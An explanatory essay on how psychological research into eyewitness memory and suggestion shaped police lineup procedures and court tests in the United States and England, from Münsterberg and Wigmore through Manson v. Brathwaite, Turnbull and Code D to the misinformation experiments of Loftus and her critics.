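# How eyewitness memory research changed police and court practice

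## What a lineup tests and how suggestion distorts it

Eyewitness identification is a witness's recognition of a stranger as the person who committed a crime. Police use it to decide whom to arrest, and prosecutors use it to prove who did it. The National Research Council's *Identifying the Culprit* (2014), a committee's review of the science for American police and courts, cites an estimate that at least 80,000 US witnesses identify a suspect each year. Some of these witnesses are wrong. The Innocence Project, a US organisation, collects cases of people cleared after conviction, and *European exonerations* (2026) reports that about 69% of those convictions relied on a mistaken witness.

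Psychologists have studied such mistakes for more than a century. Much of their work concerns suggestion, which means anything in a question, procedure or comment that points a witness towards an answer. Since the 1970s they have run experiments to work out what police and judges should do differently, and some of the findings are now in statutes, police manuals and jury instructions. Their adoption took decades, and in that time researchers revised some of their own advice.

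### Why memories change

Psychologists divide remembering into encoding, storage and retrieval, and errors can occur at each stage. At encoding, a witness takes in only a small part of the scene. Someone who sees a square-jawed man with a moustache for a few seconds may store little more than the jaw and the moustache, features many men share. No later procedure can recover a detail the witness never stored.

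When witnesses recall an event, they rebuild it from whatever was stored, together with general knowledge, expectations and things they have learned since. The National Research Council notes that people who retell an experience smooth over inconsistencies, borrow from other people's accounts and drop fine details, usually without noticing. The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett gave the classic demonstration in 1932. His students heard an unfamiliar story, "The War of the Ghosts", and retold it after various intervals. Their versions drifted towards what they already knew about the world, and the drift grew with time, according to *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* (2026).

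Information from other people can change a memory in a similar way. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* (Wise, Sartori and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of an officer who asks, "Did the perpetrator have blond hair?" A witness who hadn't noticed the hair may remember it as blond a week later, forget that the idea came from the question, and believe they saw it. Newspapers, relatives and other witnesses can supply details in the same way. According to Wise and colleagues, witnesses are generally unaware of the change, and it is very hard, perhaps impossible, to recover the original memory. Experimenters have measured this misinformation effect since the 1970s. *Evaluating witness testimony* (2021) cites a 2006 survey in which 94% of 64 memory experts agreed that memory reflects later information as well as what the witness saw.

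The mechanism is less settled. *Epistemic innocence and the production of false memory beliefs* (2018) describes one account, in which recalling a memory makes it briefly unstable, and false details available at that moment can become part of it as it settles again, a process neuroscientists call reconsolidation. But Levy, Mika and colleagues looked for the predicted interference in three experiments and found none (*Behavioral reconsolidation interference with episodic memory within-subjects is elusive*, 2018). Van Schie, van Veen and colleagues had also failed to reproduce a result in which new learning changed a memory only if people had just recalled it (*Modification of episodic memories by novel learning*, 2017). This dispute hardly matters to a court, since witnesses' reports change whichever account is right.

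A witness's confidence can change independently of their memory, perhaps just from repeating the story. *Eyewitness accuracy and retrieval effort* (2022) reports that repeated recall raised people's confidence in their incorrect memories by about a quarter of a standard deviation and left their confidence in correct ones almost unchanged. Although this is a small effect from one study, it is a problem for courts because judges and jurors can see how sure a witness is but not whether the witness is right.

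### How police run a lineup

A lineup is a test in which a witness views one suspect among several fillers, people whom the police know to be innocent. Lineups can be live, but American police mostly use photo arrays, which are lineups made of photographs. In a 2013 survey cited by the National Research Council, 94% of responding agencies used photo arrays and 21% used live lineups. About 62% used showups, in which an officer shows the witness just one person, usually near the scene and within a couple of hours of the crime.

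A lineup procedure starts when an investigator suspects a particular person, who may or may not be the culprit. Most of the reasoning about lineups depends on distinguishing the suspect from the culprit. The suspicion can be weak, since US police don't need probable cause to put someone's photograph in an array, which doesn't involve seizing anybody.

An array usually holds six to nine photographs, and many departments find the fillers by entering the suspect's race, sex, hair colour and other features into an image database. An officer can reject any filler who looks wrong. Researchers recommend that every filler should fit the witness's description of the culprit as well as the suspect does. Pennekamp, Ramey and colleagues (2026), in *Does visual attention to diagnostic facial features predict eyewitness identification accuracy?*, call a lineup that meets this condition fair and one in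 which the suspect stands out biased. If the fillers all closely resemble the suspect, however, even a witness with a decent memory will struggle, and there is evidence that fillers who fit the description but otherwise look different from the suspect work better.

The important instruction the witness then hears is that the culprit may or may not be present. Without it, a witness may reasonably assume that the police have put the culprit in the lineup, and treat the task as finding the best match. Bell, Menne and Buchner (2026) note in *Validating a multinomial processing tree model for measuring confidence in lineups* that, in experiments, people guess more when the instructions imply that the culprit is probably there.

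Who shows the photographs matters too. An officer who knows which one is the suspect can give this away by a pause or a glance, without meaning to. Double-blind administration removes the problem by giving the job to someone who doesn't know. A small department may have nobody to spare, and the National Research Council describes a substitute called the folder shuffle:

- The investigator puts six photographs into six folders, shuffles them, and adds two folders of blank paper at the bottom, so that the witness can't tell which photograph is the last.
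- The witness opens one folder at a time, with the cover blocking the officer's view.

The shuffle produces a sequential lineup, in which the witness sees one face at a time. In a simultaneous lineup, the witness sees all the faces together.

The witness now picks someone or rejects the lineup. The officer should immediately ask how sure the witness is and write down the answer, called the confidence statement, in the witness's own words, because later comments can change it. Bell and colleagues showed 1,565 people a staged crime with four culprits and gave each person four lineups. After each decision, participants read either that they had done very well and agreed with most people, or that their answer was unexpected. This feedback was unrelated to whether they were right, but it changed how confident they were in the choice they had already made. A detective who says "Good, you have identified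 the suspect!" has much the same effect on a real witness, and the jury may hear only the inflated confidence at trial.

### What a pick is worth

A lineup has six possible outcomes.

| The witness | Culprit in the lineup | Culprit not in the lineup |
| --- | --- | --- |
| picks the suspect | correct identification | innocent person identified |
| picks a filler | error that police can see | error that police can see |
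| picks nobody | culprit missed | correct rejection |

In a real case the police don't know which column they are in. They see only the row. This is why fillers are useful: a witness who chooses a filler has made a mistake, everyone knows it, and the filler goes home. A witness who picks an innocent suspect has made a mistake that looks exactly like a success, and it strengthens a suspicion that the police already had. A showup gives no such protection, since every wrong "yes" lands on the suspect. (Police have a real reason for using showups anyway, which is that they can clear an innocent person in minutes.)

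In a fair lineup, the fillers protect an innocent suspect by drawing most of the wrong picks. In a hypothetical set of 150 six-person lineups, 100 contain the culprit and 50 don't. Witnesses correctly pick the culprit in 50 of the first group. In the second group they pick someone 36% of the time, for a total of 18 picks, all of them wrong. If the lineups are fair, the innocent suspects draw a sixth of those picks, or 3. The police then have 53 identifications of suspects, of which 3, or about 6%, are wrong.

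Now suppose the innocent suspect stands out and draws half of the 18 picks. Then 9 of the 59 identifications, about 15%, are wrong. Only the photographs around the suspect have changed; the witnesses' memories are no worse than before, and they are no more eager to choose.

These invented rates are close to what experiments produce. Wixted and Mickes (2025), in *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field*, reanalysed a large online study in which participants who viewed simultaneous lineups picked the culprit in 64% of the lineups that contained him and picked someone in 40% of those that didn't. Making the suspect stand out also has the expected effect. *Experimental validation of a multinomial processing tree model for analyzing eyewitness identification* (2022) describes how one team made lineups unfair by adding a large birthmark to every face except the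 suspect's. *A validation of the two-high threshold eyewitness identification model* (2022) describes another experiment, in which people watched a video of a man stealing a purse. Those who then saw poorly matched fillers picked the suspect significantly more often than those who saw well-matched ones.

The model that Bell and colleagues use makes the one-sixth rule explicit. For a six-person lineup without the culprit, it gives

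P(witness picks the innocent suspect) = (1 − d) × [b + (1 − b) × g/6]

Here d is the probability that the witness detects that the culprit is absent. If that fails, b is the probability that the witness picks the suspect because he stands out, and g is the probability that a witness who does not do so guesses. "Guess" is a broad term here: it covers someone who sincerely settles for the closest match. In a fair lineup b is zero and the suspect gets a sixth of the guesses. Better fillers lower b, and neutral instructions lower g. (Researchers have another framework, signal detection theory, for separating how well witnesses tell guilty from innocent suspects from how willing they are to choose at all.)

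The calculation makes two simplifications. It holds correct identifications at 50 in both versions, although a guilty suspect who stands out would also attract extra picks. Counting those picks would slightly lower the biased lineup's error rate, but they would not come from memory. The more serious simplification is the assumption that two thirds of lineups contain the culprit. Nobody knows the true share for most police forces. Wixted and Mickes report an estimate that 65% of the lineups in a Houston field study held an innocent suspect, and they know of no comparable figure for anywhere else. The estimate comes from fitting a statistical model to 348 lineups. The original model required unbiased lineups, and critics have questioned whether these were, but a version that allowed for bias gave the same answer. With the Houston estimate and the same witnesses, about 18% of suspect identifications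 would be wrong in fair lineups and about 40% in biased ones. The value of a pick therefore depends heavily on how good the police's reasons for suspecting the person were before they called the witness in.

The one-sixth rule can fail even when everyone in the lineup fits the description. Police sometimes suspect a man because he resembles a published picture of the culprit, and sometimes the witness has already seen him on social media. Either can make witnesses pick an innocent suspect more often than the rule predicts.

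### What the justice system can control

In 1978 the psychologist Gary Wells divided the factors that affect eyewitness accuracy into two kinds, a distinction that has shaped the field since. System variables, such as fillers and instructions, are those the justice system controls. Estimator variables, such as lighting and the distance between witness and culprit, are those it can't control and can only take into account afterwards. Experiments on lighting can help a judge or jury estimate how far to trust a particular witness. Because the police can change the instructions they read out, experiments on instructions can also prevent errors.

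In the United States, the changes police and courts must make depend partly on where they are. State courts, which try most crimes, are separate from federal courts, but both must give defendants at least the protection that the US Supreme Court finds in the Constitution. A state's legislature or judges can set stricter standards for its own police and courts, and several states have done so for eyewitness evidence.

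The law can act on an identification at four points. The first is police procedure, where a statute or a department's policy can require, say, double-blind administration. The second is admissibility, which the defence can challenge before trial by asking for a suppression hearing, where a judge decides whether to keep the identification from the jury. Wise and colleagues point out that these hearings have a practical weakness, because defendants have no right to a lawyer at a photo array and so the defence usually wasn't there to see what happened. If the identification is admitted, the judge may allow expert testimony, in which a psychologist explains the research to the jury. The judge can also make some of the same points in the jury instructions, the directions on law that jurors receive before they deliberate.

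Rules for running lineups can affect more cases than expert testimony or jury instructions can. The National Research Council observes that the great majority of US criminal cases end in a plea bargain, so usually no jury hears an expert or an instruction about the witness. Lineup rules apply in those cases too, provided that officers follow them. Judges have limited means of enforcing the rules, because state lineup statutes typically let a court consider a breach when it weighs the evidence but rarely require it to exclude the identification.

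## Courts reject psychology and write their own tests, 1908–1984

The test that federal judges use to decide whether a jury may hear about a suggestive identification dates from 1977. It was not based on any experiments, although psychologists had by then been offering courts their results on suggestion for about seventy years.

### Münsterberg's case against the courts

The experiments began in Europe. According to *Alfred Binet and the psychology of testimony*, the French psychologist Binet laid the foundation for a "science of testimony" in his 1900 book on suggestibility. In one experiment he showed schoolchildren a card with several objects fixed to it, including a button glued to the board. He then asked either how the button was attached or what colour the thread was, although there was no thread. Leading questions like the second produced more errors than letting the children write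 down what they remembered. William Stern took up the idea in Germany in 1902 and founded a journal for it the next year. According to Sporer's *A Brief History of the Psychology of Testimony*, the United States and Britain had nothing like central Europe's busy experimental field.

Hugo Münsterberg, a German who ran Harvard's psychology laboratory, took the work to the American public in magazine articles and then in a best-selling book. Münsterberg (1908) complained in *On the Witness Stand* that teachers, doctors and even businessmen were willing to learn from psychology, but "The lawyer alone is obdurate." He wrote for general readers because he thought lawyers would change only under pressure from public opinion.

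He had recently made the kind of mistake he was writing about. Burglars had broken into his house while he was at the seaside, and he testified at the trial that they had come in through a cellar window, dripped candle wax on the second floor and packed a clock in wrapping paper. In fact they had broken the lock of the cellar door, the wax was in the attic, and the clock was in a tablecloth. He blamed suggestion for his mistake about the window. The police and everyone in the house had assumed the burglars came in that way, so he never examined the door.

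The book's most vivid experiments are staged events. In one, at a scholarly meeting in Göttingen, a clown ran in, followed by a man with a revolver. They shouted, struggled, fired a shot and ran out, all in under twenty seconds. Only the president knew that the scene had been rehearsed, and he asked the audience for written reports. Forty jurists, psychologists and physicians handed one in. Thirteen left out more than half of the details the organisers scored, and thirty-four reported something that hadn't happened. Only four noticed that the man with the revolver was bareheaded.

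Two less dramatic experiments were more useful to a court. In the first, children looked at three detailed pictures for fifteen seconds each, wrote down what they remembered, and underlined what they would swear to. The underlined parts contained almost as many mistakes as the rest. *On the Witness Stand* reports the same result for adults, to a smaller "and yet still surprising degree". In the second, about forty children and adults studied a picture of a farmer's room and immediately answered questions about it, including some about things that weren't there, such as a stove. Only 59% of the answers to the suggestive questions were correct, and people who accepted the stove went on to say where it stood. Münsterberg gives no figure for the neutral questions, so it is unclear how much of the error came from the wording.

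Münsterberg wanted courts to test individual witnesses for their type of memory and their suggestibility. His evidence that such tests would work was thin. He had asked a hundred students which of two paper squares was darker, a light grey or a dark blue, and about a fifth wrongly chose the grey. He then asked the class to watch everything he did. While staring at a spinning colour wheel in his right hand, he used his left to write with a pencil, lay his watch on the table and take out a cigarette. Eighteen students noticed nothing that the left hand did, and fourteen of them had also got the grey square wrong. If the two mistakes were unrelated, the overlap should have been about four. The association is strong, but it comes from one class. Münsterberg concluded from it that a test taking a few seconds could identify people whose minds were "probably unfit to report" what they had witnessed,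 and he proposed to discount their sworn evidence.

### Which of Wigmore's objections were fair

John Henry Wigmore, the leading American scholar of evidence law, replied in 1909 with a satire in the *Illinois Law Review* about an imaginary trial. Members of the legal profession sue Münsterberg for libel. Their lawyer humiliates him in a long cross-examination, and the jury awards the plaintiffs one dollar.

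One of Wigmore's complaints was that American lawyers could hardly have ignored research that almost nobody had published in English. The complaint was fair, since Bornstein and Penrod (2008), in *Hugo Who?*, confirm that most of the experimental work was in German. They also find that Wigmore knew the literature more widely than Hugo Münsterberg, whom he was mocking. Wigmore's bibliography even included a 1906 book on psychology and legal evidence by George Arnold, a British official in Burma.

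He also argued that the science was too immature to do what Münsterberg promised. This was fair as well, and some of the evidence is in *On the Witness Stand*, which reports that some experiments found hardly more errors after a week than after a day, while others found that errors rose steadily with time. Psychologists who couldn't yet agree on how delay affects memory couldn't tell a judge what a three-week delay had done to a particular witness.

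The most lasting objection is that a jury can't use an average error rate to decide whether a particular witness is wrong about the defendant. The Göttingen experiment, for example, shows that observers make many mistakes, but not whether a witness at trial has made one. Doyle (2012), in *Ready for the Psychologists*, explains the objection as a difference between how many mistakes witnesses make and who makes them.

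I think this objection holds against a psychologist who tells a court that witnesses are unreliable, but it is weak against another use of the research.

It is a much weaker argument against changing how police and lawyers question witnesses. If asking about "the stove" makes people remember a stove, a neutral question prevents some errors, and nobody needs to know which witnesses would have made them. Wells made much the same distinction seventy years later, when he separated system variables from estimator variables. Münsterberg had the evidence to argue for changing the questions, but he spent most of his effort on diagnosing witnesses.

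Psychologists came to remember the satire as a crushing defeat for their discipline. Doyle thinks they misread it, since Wigmore was one of psychology's earliest supporters in the legal profession and hoped the two fields would work together once the science was ready. That didn't happen in Wigmore's or Münsterberg's lifetime. Münsterberg's German nationalism brought him ridicule during the First World War, he died in 1916, and psychologists largely stopped studying testimony in the late 1920s. When the US Supreme Court took up eyewitness identification in the 1960s, it had very little recent experimental work to consult.

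### A right to a lawyer, but not at a photo array

On 12 June 1967 the Court decided three identification cases together. In *United States v. Wade*, an FBI agent had put Wade, who was charged with bank robbery, in a lineup without telling his lawyer. Each man in the lineup wore strips of tape on his face, as the robber had, and spoke the robber's words. Before the lineup, the witnesses had seen Wade in the courtroom with an FBI agent. Justice William Brennan relied on legal writers and known miscarriages of justice in treating suggestion as a major cause of wrongful convictions. The Court held that a defendant has a right to a lawyer at any lineup held after indictment, or formal charging.

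The lawyer's main job at a lineup is to watch. A defendant who doesn't know what to look for can't later tell a judge that the witnesses talked to each other or that an officer nodded. In *Gilbert v. California*, for example, about a hundred witnesses to various robberies sat in a Los Angeles auditorium and identified Gilbert in one another's presence.

*Gilbert* also barred the prosecution from telling the jury that the witness picked the defendant at such a lineup if the police held it without the lawyer. The witness may still point to the defendant in the courtroom if the prosecution shows by clear and convincing evidence that this identification has an "independent source" in the witness's memory of the crime. This exception is generous, because a witness in a courtroom can see who is sitting in the defendant's chair. The National Research Council observes that judges have been very tolerant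 of such identifications, even after suggestive procedures.

Brennan wrote that a lawyer might no longer be necessary at lineups if legislatures or police departments adopted regulations that removed the risk of suggestion. Congress responded in 1968 with a statute that declared eyewitness testimony admissible in federal trials but set no rules for lineups.

The Court soon narrowed the right to counsel at identification procedures. In *Kirby v. Illinois* (1972) it confirmed that the right starts only with formal proceedings. Police hold many identification procedures before then. In *United States v. Ash* (1973) it excluded photo arrays altogether. Nearly three years after a bank robbery, a prosecutor preparing for trial had shown witnesses five colour photographs. The majority reasoned that a lawyer is there to help the accused when he faces the prosecution in person, and Ash wasn't in the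 room. It added that the defence could show the witnesses the same photographs.

Brennan dissented, and he had the stronger argument if the lawyer's job is to watch, since Ash wasn't there to watch for himself. A defence lawyer can obtain the photographs afterwards, but they don't record what the officer said while the witness was looking at them. American police mostly use photo arrays, so after *Ash* the protection of *Wade* applied only to a procedure that became uncommon.

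### From Stovall to the Manson test

The third case of 1967, *Stovall v. Denno*, gave defendants a different protection, based on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair legal proceedings. This protection doesn't depend on formal charges or on whether the procedure is live. Police had taken Theodore Stovall, in handcuffs, to the hospital room of a woman who had survived a stabbing in which her husband died. He was the only Black man there. An officer asked her whether he was the man, and she said he was. The Court asked whether the procedure was "so unnecessarily suggestive and conducive to irreparable mistaken identification" that it denied him due process. It ruled against Stovall because it found the showup suggestive but necessary, as the witness might have died before the police could arrange a lineup.

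The Supreme Court has found that an identification failed this kind of test only once, in *Foster v. California* (1969). The police put Foster, who was nearly six feet tall, in a lineup with two men about half a foot shorter, and only he wore a leather jacket like the robber's. The witness thought Foster was the man but wasn't sure, and still wasn't sure after the police brought the two of them together in a room. About a week later, the police held a second lineup in which Foster was the only man from the first, and this time the witness was convinced. The Court held that the police had made the identification all but inevitable.

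Under *Stovall*, courts mainly considered whether the police had a good reason for using a suggestive procedure. *Neil v. Biggers* (1972) shifted attention to whether the witness was likely to be right anyway. A woman in Nashville had been raped by a stranger and over the next seven months had picked nobody from a series of lineups, showups and photographs. The police then walked Biggers past her and had him repeat the attacker's words, and she had "no doubt" he was the man. The Court acknowledged that a seven-month delay would usually count heavily against an identification. It allowed this one because she had spent up to half an hour with her attacker, had given a thorough description, and was certain. It also counted in her favour that she had earlier refused to choose anyone.

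*Manson v. Brathwaite* (1977) made this approach general. Jimmy Glover, an undercover state trooper, had bought heroin through a partly open apartment door in Hartford, Connecticut. He described the seller to a colleague, who guessed that it was Nowell Brathwaite and left a single photograph of Brathwaite on Glover's desk. Two days later Glover looked at it and identified him as the seller. The state admitted that using one photograph was suggestive and unnecessary.

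Under the Manson test, a judge first asks whether the procedure was unnecessarily suggestive. If it was, the judge uses five factors to assess whether the identification is still reliable, and weighs them against what the Court called the corrupting effect of the suggestion.

The alternative was to exclude every identification that came from an unnecessarily suggestive procedure. The Court conceded that this would deter the police more, but objected that it would keep reliable evidence from juries and sometimes let guilty people go free. The Court thought the risk of losing the evidence would make the police careful enough. It added that jurors could judge for themselves an identification with some questionable feature. It held that "reliability is the linchpin" in deciding whether to admit an identification, and let Brathwaite's conviction stand.

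### Where the five factors came from, and why they are circular

The National Research Council notes that the Court took the factors from earlier rulings, not from research. *Biggers* introduces them as considerations "indicated by our cases". Three of them appear in *Wade*, where Brennan listed factors for deciding whether a courtroom identification had an independent source.

| Factor | In the *Wade* list? | What the Court found in *Manson* | Can suggestion inflate it? |
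| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opportunity to view the criminal | Yes | Two to three minutes, within two feet, in natural light | Yes, if the witness is the source |
| Degree of attention | No | A trained officer on duty | Yes, if the witness is the source |
| Accuracy of the earlier description | Yes | Height, build, hair and cheekbones, given within minutes | No, if somebody wrote it down first |
| Certainty at the identification | No | "No question whatsoever" | Yes |
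| Time since the crime | Yes | Two days | No |

A suggestive procedure can inflate both of the factors that *Wade* didn't list. Two items from *Wade* also dropped out: whether the witness had previously picked somebody else, and whether they had previously failed to pick the defendant. A detective's later comment can't alter either one, because both are facts about what the witness did.

Suppose a witness saw a robber for a few seconds across a dark street, and an officer shows her one photograph and tells her she has done well. She is now sure. When a judge asks months later how well she saw the man, she pictures a clear face and thinks she must have had a good look and paid attention. Her answers satisfy three of the five factors, but the officer's conduct helped to produce all three, so a worse procedure can make it easier for the prosecution to show that the procedure did no harm. Experiments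 later measured this kind of inflation in witnesses' certainty and in their reports of their view and attention.

The Court could reply that judges are supposed to weigh the corrupting effect of the suggestion against the signs of reliability. But without a confidence statement taken beforehand, judges usually can't tell how much of a witness's certainty came from the procedure, so they weigh the suggestion against evidence it has already altered. In *Manson* itself, for example, the factor concerns certainty at the time of the identification, but the Court relied on the words "no question whatsoever" from Glover's trial testimony about eight months later.

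Justice Thurgood Marshall, joined by Brennan, recognized much of this in a 1977 dissent. He wrote that a witness's certainty was worthless as a sign of accuracy, and that it was hard to imagine a police officer admitting doubts in court. Later research supports him about certainty at trial, but not about certainty recorded immediately after a fair lineup. He cited studies of how readily juries believe mistaken witnesses. He also disputed the majority's view of what is lost when courts exclude identifications. Excluding drugs found in an illegal search loses good evidence, he argued, but a suggestive identification may be bad evidence, and if it convicts the wrong man, the guilty one also goes free.

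Marshall's weakest argument was that exclusion would do little harm to prosecutions because the police could always hold another, fair lineup. By then the witness has seen the suspect's face in the suggestive procedure and may recognise it from there, as seems to have happened in *Foster*. Automatic exclusion would therefore sometimes lose a case for good, as the majority feared, and its defenders have to argue that the deterrence is worth this. New York's highest court was less worried about the loss. In *People v. Adams* (1981), it reasoned that excluding a suggestive showup needn't deprive the prosecution of reliable evidence, because the witness could still identify the defendant in court if the identification had an independent source. But this relies on the courtroom identification, which is a poor test of memory.

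Several state courts have since modified or replaced the Manson test under state law. The federal test has changed only once, in 2012, when the Supreme Court limited it to cases where police arranged the suggestive circumstances.

### England regulates the procedure

English law took a different approach after two wrongful convictions came to light in 1974. Two witnesses had identified Luke Dougherty as a shoplifter, although he had been on a coach outing at the time. Eight witnesses had identified Laszlo Virag as a man who stole from parking meters and shot at the police, and one of them, a police officer, said the face was imprinted on his brain. The government asked a committee under Lord Devlin, a retired judge of Britain's highest court, to review the law.

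The Devlin Report (1976) collected figures on identification parades, the English term for live lineups. In England and Wales in 1973, the police prosecuted 347 people solely on identification by one or more witnesses, and courts convicted 74% of them. The committee recommended a statute requiring judges to direct juries that such evidence alone is not enough to convict, except in unusual circumstances.

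Devlin's committee also heard about the psychological research, and set it aside for reasons Wigmore might have given. It said that psychologists' conclusions were not yet widely enough accepted, or well enough suited to the needs of courts, to be a basis for changing procedure. So lawyers reasoning about cases produced the English reforms, as they had the American test. The English lawyers had just studied eight sincere witnesses who were all wrong, which may be why they trusted a witness's certainty less than their American counterparts did.

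The Court of Appeal acted before Parliament did. In *R v Turnbull*, which it decided in 1976 and which appeared in the law reports in 1977, it rejected Devlin's near-ban on convictions from identification alone and made the quality of the evidence decisive. Where a case depends wholly or substantially on an identification that the defence disputes, the judge must:

- warn the jury of the special need for caution, and explain that a convincing witness can be mistaken and that several witnesses can all be mistaken;
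- tell the jury to examine the circumstances, such as the distance, the light, the length of the observation, and any difference between the first description and the defendant's appearance;
- stop the case if the identification is poor, for example a fleeting glance, and no other evidence supports it.

Much of the second item overlaps with the Manson factors. The list doesn't include the witness's certainty, and the judge in effect warns jurors not to be impressed by it. The Court of Appeal also said it would quash a conviction if a judge's failure to follow the guidance made the verdict unsafe, which gave trial judges a strong reason to comply.

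*Turnbull* governs trials. It left identification parades to Home Office circulars, which had advised the police for decades but lacked the force of law. The Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 changed that by requiring the Home Secretary to issue codes of practice and put them before Parliament. The identification code, Code D, took effect in January 1986. It required an officer of at least inspector's rank, from outside the investigation, to run the parade. The suspect stood among at least eight people who resembled him, chose his own place in the line, and could have a solicitor present. The officer had to tell the witness that the person they saw might not be there. These rules include several that psychologists now recommend, but not double-blind administration, because the officer running the parade still knew who the suspect was.

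As first passed, the Act made it a disciplinary offence for an officer to breach the code. It also requires courts to take the code into account wherever it is relevant to a question before them. A breach doesn't automatically exclude the evidence, but under section 78 the judge may exclude evidence if admitting it would make the proceedings so unfair that the court ought not to admit it. Judges have used this power when the police failed to hold a parade that the code required.

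English judges therefore have discretion, as American judges do, and a suspect may lose under either system even after a bad procedure. But an English judge can compare what the police did with a written rule, whether or not the witness is sure. A judge who admits the evidence should still tell the jury about any breach and explain its possible effect. The House of Lords said so in *R v Forbes* (2000), although it upheld the conviction in that case, where the police had wrongly held no parade. The Manson test sets no procedure for the police to follow, and once a judge has found an identification reliable, it doesn't require anyone to tell the jury that the procedure was suggestive.

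## The experiments that measured suggestion, 1974–1998

While the Supreme Court was developing the Manson test, Elizabeth Loftus, a psychologist at the University of Washington, was showing students films of car crashes. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025) recall in *The history of an idea* that she had been studying memory for words and concepts and wanted to do research with a more obvious practical use. She showed everyone the same event and varied only what they read about it afterwards, so she could measure how much of the error came from the wording, which Münsterberg could not do.

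### One verb in a question about a crash

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven clips of traffic accidents, none longer than thirty seconds. After each clip, the students described the accident in writing and answered questions, including how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other. Nine students read the word "hit", and four other groups of nine read "smashed", "collided", "bumped" or "contacted" instead.

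Students who read "smashed" estimated 40.8 miles an hour on average, and those who read "contacted" estimated 31.8, with the other verbs in between. The real speed affected their estimates much less. Four of the films showed staged crashes at known speeds, and the students estimated 37.7 miles an hour for a crash at 20, and 39.7 and 36.1 for two crashes at 40.

A student unsure whether the cars were going 30 or 40 might choose 40 because the question said "smashed", so the speed estimates alone didn't show that anyone's memory had changed. Loftus and Palmer therefore showed another 150 students a film with a four-second crash. They asked fifty how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other, fifty the same question with "hit", and fifty nothing about speed. A week later they asked everyone, "Did you see any broken glass?" There was none in the film. Sixteen of the "smashed"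 group said yes, compared with seven of the "hit" group and six of those who hadn't been asked about speed. The difference remained among people who had given similar speed estimates, so the verb had affected more than the estimates. Loftus and Palmer proposed that what people saw and what the question implied had merged into one memory.

This experiment supports letting witnesses describe an event in their own words before police interviewers ask about details, but the support is weaker than its fame suggests. Even in the "smashed" group, 34 of the 50 correctly said there was no glass. The verb's effect on speed estimates has also been hard to reproduce. In *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?*, Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg (2024) tested 1,204 people online and found no overall effect of the verb, even when they compared "smashed" with "contacted". They also list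 several earlier failures going back to 1978. However, they used a single clip, and they point out that people today have seen far more crash footage than students had in 1974.

A larger replication, in about twenty languages, is in preparation. In *Replication Through a Kaleidoscope*, Zwaan reports an interview in which Loftus recalled that the students may have heard breaking glass, although they saw none. If so, some of the sixteen may have based their false memory partly on the sound. That can't explain the difference between the groups, since they all watched the same film.

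The students' answers also had no consequences. They were estimating speed, which people judge badly anyway, in a crash that hurt nobody they knew. The experiment can't show how much a single verb would change the estimate of someone who had been in one of the cars.

### The stop sign and the yield sign

The misinformation effect has better support from a second set of experiments. In *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978) used colour slides of a red Datsun turning at a junction and knocking down a pedestrian. Half the viewers saw the car stopped at a stop sign, and the other half saw it at a yield (give way) sign. They then answered twenty questions, the seventeenth of which asked whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was stopped at one of the two signs. For about half of the 195 students in the main experiment, the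 question named the wrong sign. After twenty minutes on an unrelated task, everybody saw pairs of slides and chose the slide in each pair that they had seen before.

Among students whose question named the right sign, 75% chose correctly, compared with 41% of those whose question named the wrong one. If the misled students had only forgotten the sign, guessing would have made 50% of them correct, so the question was pushing them towards the wrong sign.

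Another experiment in the series, with 648 students, varied when the misleading question was asked. Of the students asked straight after the slides, 46% later chose the correct sign, compared with only 31.5% of those asked just before the test, up to a week after the slides. In the second group, students who chose wrongly were on average more confident than those who chose correctly. A detective who introduces a false detail in a follow-up interview may therefore do more damage than one who does so at the scene, and the witness's confidence in the detail will not help to reveal the error.

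However, a road sign is a minor part of an accident, and the students had no reason to expect a trick. *The history of an idea* describes a later study that partly answers this objection. Military personnel went through a highly stressful thirty-minute interrogation as part of their training, and some later received misinformation about it, including about who the aggressive interrogator was. They too were vulnerable to misinformation, despite their training, the stress, and the fact that they had been looking at the man's face.

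### Does the original memory survive?

Loftus and colleagues had considered whether their students remembered the real sign and were just going along with the questionnaire. At the end of one experiment, they told students that the questionnaire might have misled them, then asked which sign they had seen and which sign it had mentioned. Of the 17 misled students who had chosen the wrong sign, only two (12%) now got both answers right. The group was small, and the check was demanding because a student who had forgotten what the questionnaire mentioned would also have failed it.

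Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza made a more serious objection in 1985, arguing that misinformation can lower scores on this kind of test without harming anybody's memory. In their experiments, people watched slides of a theft and later read an account that changed some details. A hammer in the slides might become a screwdriver in the account, and in the usual test people would then choose between the two tools.

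Suppose 100 people see the hammer and 40 remember it. If they read nothing misleading, those 40 answer correctly and the other 60 guess between hammer and screwdriver, so 30 more are right and the total is 70. Now suppose they all read an account that mentions a screwdriver, and the same 40 still remember the hammer. Of the other 60, 40 remember the screwdriver from the account and reasonably choose it, while 20 guess and 10 are right. The total falls to 50, although no one has lost a memory. It falls further if some people remember both tools and trust the experimenter's account over their own memory.

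McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore changed the test to offer a choice between the hammer and a wrench, which nobody had seen or read about. If reading about the screwdriver erased nothing, 40 people remember the hammer, half of the other 60 guess correctly, and the total is 70 again. If it erased the hammer from 20 people's memories, 20 remember it, half of the other 80 guess correctly, and the total is 60. Across six experiments, misled people scored 37% on the usual test, against 72% for people who hadn't been misled. On the modified test, the scores were 72% and 75%. McCloskey and Zaragoza concluded that misinformation does not impair the original memory.

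Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985), in *The Fate of Memory*, replied that the modified test was too insensitive to justify this. Half of the people who lose the memory still guess correctly, so the test misses half of the loss. In the invented example, a gap of three points would appear if six people in a hundred had lost the memory of the hammer. They described a more sensitive test, in which people divided 100 points among four tools according to how likely they thought each one was. William Benzing, a student at Washington, had used it for his honours thesis and found that misled people did worse even when the screwdriver wasn't among the options. But the effect was much smaller than on the usual test, and Loftus and colleagues conceded that a substantial part of the usual effect may come from people who never stored the original detail.

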